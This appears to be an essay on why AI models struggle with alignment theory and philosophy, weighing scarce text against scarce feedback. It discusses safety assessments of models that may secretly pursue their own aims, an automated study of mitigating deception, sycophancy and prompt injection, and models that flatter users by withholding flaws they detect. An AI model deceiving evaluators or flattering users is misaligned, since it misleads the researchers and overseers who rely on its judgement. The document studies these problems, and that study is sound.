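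Carlsmith's reply seems right about overlooked ideas but less so about overlooked flaws. A network design with a serious flaw will eventually perform badly, but a flawed definition of agency can survive for decades. Another reader of the essay argued similarly that scientists with good judgement can keep gathering evidence until the others give in, whereas nothing forces philosophers to abandon bad ideas, and those who hold them can rise in the profession and hire others like themselves.

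### Errors that more raters can't remove

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a 2026 paper from the UK AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that people make systematic errors when judging some alignment work. They call a task fuzzy if it has no clear standard of success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, anyone can see whether a picture shows a bus, even though it is hard to define what makes it show one. On other fuzzy tasks, people tend to make the same mistake. Most nineteenth-century physicists, for example, believed that light travelled through an ether, so polling more of them would not have corrected the error.

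The difference between random and shared mistakes matters when a developer hires raters. Suppose each rating of an argument is off by a bias b that all the raters share, plus a random error of typical size σ that is independent for each rater. With n raters, the average squared error of their mean rating is

b² + σ²/n

If b is 0.2 and σ is 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error is 0.36 with one rater and 0.21 with 25. Adding more raters can never bring it below 0.2, and a model trained on their ratings learns the bias. Bowkis and colleagues add that training a model to win reviewers' approval concentrates its remaining mistakes among those reviewers are least likely to notice.

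They are mainly concerned with safety assessments, which estimate the chance that a new model is secretly pursuing aims of its own. Suppose ten papers each double the odds that a model is safe. If the papers are independent, together they multiply the odds by 1,024, but if all ten depend on the same theory of how models behave, they may do little more than double the odds. Somebody has to judge how much the papers depend on one another, and a company could release a dangerous model before anyone discovers that the judgement was wrong. Physicists corrected their belief in the ether by experiment, but researchers can't safely use trial and error to align very powerful AI.

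Better training on other subjects might fix this, though it's not obvious that more alignment text would. *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, a 2025 forum post, proposes rewarding models for how well they seek the truth on questions people can grade, and relying on the habit to carry over to questions people can't grade. Graders would check whether a model updates sensibly on evidence and spots the important uncertainties. They would avoid subjects on which they hold strong opinions, so a question about student loans and university enrolment would be better than one about gun control. To test the result, developers could train a model without the alignment research published from 2020 to 2025 and see how much of it the model rediscovers.

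One reader objected that the danger is work that looks good but is subtly wrong. The reader found it quicker to do mathematics alone than to find and fix a model's plausible mistakes. The reply was that a model trained to look for subtle mistakes should also find its own, at least those that people could have found. Nobody knows how far this skill would carry over to alignment theory. Like the data-scarcity explanation, the feedback-scarcity explanation therefore depends on an assumption about transfer, namely that feedback on other subjects can't replace the missing feedback on alignment theory.

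### Four fields compared

The two explanations make different predictions about fields that are short of only one of the two things.

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Much text | **Ordinary programming:** models should be strong on either explanation | **Academic philosophy:** strong if text is the limit, weak if feedback is |
| Little text | **Formal proof in Lean:** weak if text is the limit, strong if feedback is | **Agent foundations:** models should be weak on either explanation |

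Both explanations predict that models will be strong at programming and weak at agent foundations, so comparing the two fields can't show which explanation is right. Models are indeed strong programmers, and theorists find them weak at original work in agent foundations. But agent foundations only partly lacks feedback, because its proofs can be checked, as proofs in Lean are, and models have become useful for those.

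Models are also strong at Lean, but this supports the feedback explanation only weakly, because they can draw on the vast literature of ordinary mathematics. Their failures in Brainfuck suggest that being able to check answers doesn't help unless developers use those checks in training.

Philosophy has a far larger literature than alignment theory, but its arguments are about as hard to check. If models do original philosophy well, a shortage of feedback can't be much of an obstacle. If they do it badly, a shortage of text can't fully explain their weakness in alignment theory.

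### How well models do philosophy

Models are not yet expert judges of philosophy. The part of the Conceptual Reasoning Index that tests how well they rate arguments contains a lot of ordinary philosophy, and in August 2026 the best models still scored well below its ceiling.

There is less evidence on writing philosophy. The journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* knowingly published an article that Claude had mostly written. Goldstein describes his part in *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, and compares it to a heavy-handed supervisor's work with a PhD student. He supplied the thesis, narrowed the topic, developed some of the arguments and corrected some errors. So Claude could write publishable philosophy when an expert chose what to argue and caught the mistakes. Those tasks require judgement, and the article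 doesn't show that Claude could have done them alone.

Goldstein and the journal's editor both described the article as an experiment, so its acceptance may be weaker evidence of quality than usual. The journal has since banned AI-authored content, according to Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content*. The ban is a decision about what journals are for, so it doesn't show that the article was bad.

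AI-written papers that people submit outside announced experiments seem to be worse. In a comment on Daily Nous' *If You Think You’re Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026), the philosopher Daniel Greco, who has seen such papers as both editor and referee, wrote that those he suspects of being AI-written go on for pages while saying very little. He had never come across a good paper that seemed AI-written, though he might have read one without suspecting it.

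Two contests should provide better evidence. *A Request from an AI* (Weinberg 2026) describes one that Elliott Thornley and Zachary Goodsell organised to find out how good AI is at philosophy. Its announcement, *AI Philosophy Competition*, asks for essays that are mainly AI-generated, each with a report on how the entrant produced it. Greco is one of the judges, along with David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves. Entries closed on 31 October 2026, and the results are due at the end of January. A brilliant winner would show what models can do with some human guidance and a person choosing what to submit. The contest won't show how the entries compare with philosophers' own work, because it includes no human-written essays.

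The other contest comes closer to a blind comparison. The Marc Sanders Foundation will offer an extra prize in the philosophy of mind in 2027, with AI use optional. *Sanders Foundation Adds New Prize for 2027* (Weinberg, 2026) reports that entrants must remove anything that would reveal whether they used AI. If enough people enter without AI, the judges' scores could show whether it helped. But entrants choose whether to use it, so the two groups might differ in other ways.

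Hiding AI use matters because philosophers take account of who wrote a text. In Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026), Eric Schwitzgebel argues that an expert's authorship is evidence that a view deserves thought, even if an AI could have produced the same words. Relying on authorship may be sensible when there is more to read than anyone has time for. But if experts need the author's name to decide whether an argument is worth their time, they must often be unsure from the text alone, and a model that learns only from the text has even less information than they do.

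The evidence so far fits the feedback explanation better, since models have plenty of philosophy to learn from and still seem to need an expert to choose the thesis and correct the argument. A defender of the data explanation can answer that good philosophy is scarce. That may be true, but a developer who wanted to train on more of it would still need feedback from someone who could pick it out.

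The evidence is also thin because good work is hard to recognise, as the feedback explanation holds. This makes it hard to measure how good models are, and even an excellent essay by a model might not persuade anybody. A comparison within philosophy would partly avoid this problem. Carlsmith thinks the clearest progress in philosophy has come from work that people can check formally, such as proofs that no theory can satisfy all of a set of attractive conditions. If models often found new proofs of this kind but gave poor reasons for abandoning one condition rather than another, the amount of text could hardly explain the difference, because philosophers have written about both.

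*Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay, 2026) describes Pensatura, a system Clay is developing with Caleb Ontiveros to make philosophy easier to check. It records each argument's premises, how they are meant to support the conclusion, and the objections to them, so that later work can build on the record. A working prototype deals with philosophical questions about AI research and checks formalised arguments in Lean. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from the premises, but people still have to decide whether to believe the premises, which are what philosophers mostly argue about.

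### Alignment research with a score

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), which Anthropic published in August 2026, studies what AI can do in alignment research when every attempt gets a score. It covers ten kinds of model misbehavior, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and revealing private information. For each, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature and the other agents' results, propose a training method, try it on a small model for about half an hour and receive a score.

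Three to five benchmarks measured each kind of misbehaviour. The score on each was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that started at 0.60 and reached 0.80 had closed half the gap to 1.00. The overall score was the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark, so a method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero. For all ten kinds of misbehaviour, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents never saw.

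For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in technical AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the ten problems, with up to eight hours for each method. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to surpass that idea. They scored about the same in 30 runs that started from a human idea as in 30 runs that did not.

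Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was lopsided. The human researchers submitted their ideas and never saw a result, while the agents could learn from about 150 scored attempts. This imbalance also makes the study informative. A model that gets quick and fairly reliable scores doesn't need good judgement about which idea is best, because it can try them all.

Text still seems to have mattered. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey of earlier research that the agents normally read, the best method for sycophancy closed 20.7% of the gap instead of 29.4%. There was only one run of each kind, so the difference could be due to chance. The agents also stayed close to published work, and 98% of their methods for sycophancy followed one earlier approach. The runs with and without human ideas had access to the same literature, so comparing them shows only that agents don't need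 a person to choose their starting point, not that they could do without human ideas.

Chen and colleagues say that none of this carries over easily to conceptual work. Suppose an agent wrote 150 equally good definitions of agency, and an expert rated each from 0 to 1 with a random error of about 0.15. The highest-rated definition would score about 0.4 too high by luck alone. A second expert could correct this by rating that definition afresh, but not if the same irrelevant features impressed both experts.

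When the study's agents worked on a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in a document, their best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. The same method closed only 2% of the gap on a second benchmark and widened it by 12% on a third. Experts who share a background and taste may be like a single benchmark, in that a model could learn to please them without getting any better at theory.

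### Ratings are both text and feedback

Cooper and colleagues write that AI training depends heavily on both abundant data and reliable feedback. Their dataset, which contains 2,140 expert ratings of arguments, could serve as either. A developer could add the arguments and ratings to the training text, so that a model learns to predict which arguments experts find strong, or use them to build an automatic grader and reward a model for arguments the grader rates highly. Paying experts to write and rate more arguments would therefore ease both shortages, and if models then improved, it would be hard to tell which shortage had been limiting them.

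Either use depends on experts agreeing about what is good. The small circle of people who rated these arguments mostly agreed, but the field as a whole agrees much less. Carlsmith quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that people in effective altruism had argued for ten years about whether to believe Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano, another leading alignment researcher. Yudkowsky said that both of them were honest and people still couldn't work out who was right.

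More text from both sides would not settle such a dispute for a model. In pretraining, a model learns to predict what comes next, so it does well if it continues Yudkowsky's posts as Yudkowsky would and Christiano's as Christiano would. It can do this perfectly without any view about which of them is right. Ten times as much text by people who disagree could therefore make a model better at imitating each school without helping it choose between them.

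Plentiful text may not be enough to teach a model which papers are important. Finance and accounting have large literatures, but *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) found that models judged whether a paper was correct much better than whether it was important. Most submitted papers are correct, so editors often have to decide based on importance, and the models gave them little help with that. Human referees also disagree widely about importance, and have rejected papers that later became classics. A model trained on their reports would learn to write convincing ones, but its judgement might be little better than theirs.

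But text does contain some judgement. On the forums, readers vote on posts, and commenters object and sometimes change their minds, so a model can learn which arguments people found convincing, though those arguments may still be wrong. These discussions would probably help most where theorists eventually came to agree, because a model could then learn from both the bad arguments and the reasons people gave them up.

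### Difficulty, effort and flattery

Alignment theory may be harder than the subjects in which models do well. Philosophers looked for a satisfactory standard for logical uncertainty for decades without finding one, and they weren't short of training data in the sense that a model is. If difficulty were the main problem, though, experts should struggle too, and the gap between them and models should be no larger than in other subjects. Models also answer nearly all of the index's questions about decision theory correctly, so not everything in the field is hard for them. Inventing concepts may well be hard for everyone, in which case neither more text nor more feedback would quickly make models good at it.

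Developers have also put little effort into training models for this work. Carlsmith points out that AI is generally much better at tasks people have tried hard to make it good at, which takes suitable tools, interfaces and a lot of adjustment to the training. Companies have commercial reasons to do this for programming and biology, but hardly any to do it for agent foundations. In alignment theory, low effort is hard to separate from the two main explanations, because much of the effort would go into collecting texts and paying experts to rate answers. If a company spent heavily on both and models still made no progress, low effort would no longer be a good explanation.

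Finally, models may detect flaws that they don't report to a user who seems to want agreement. Wentworth and Demski both complained that models approved of whatever they proposed, and a model that does this is useless as a critic even if it could have found the flaw. A researcher could test for this by showing a model the same flawed argument twice, once as the user's own work and once as a rival's. If the model found the flaw only in the rival's version, the problem would be flattery rather than ignorance. Flattery can't be the whole explanation, since models are also worse than experts at rating arguments when nobody has told them what to think. But it may be the easiest of these problems to reduce, because Chen and colleagues could measure sycophancy, and their agents closed about a quarter of the gap in a small model. However, their benchmarks mostly used cases in which somebody already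 knew that the user was wrong.
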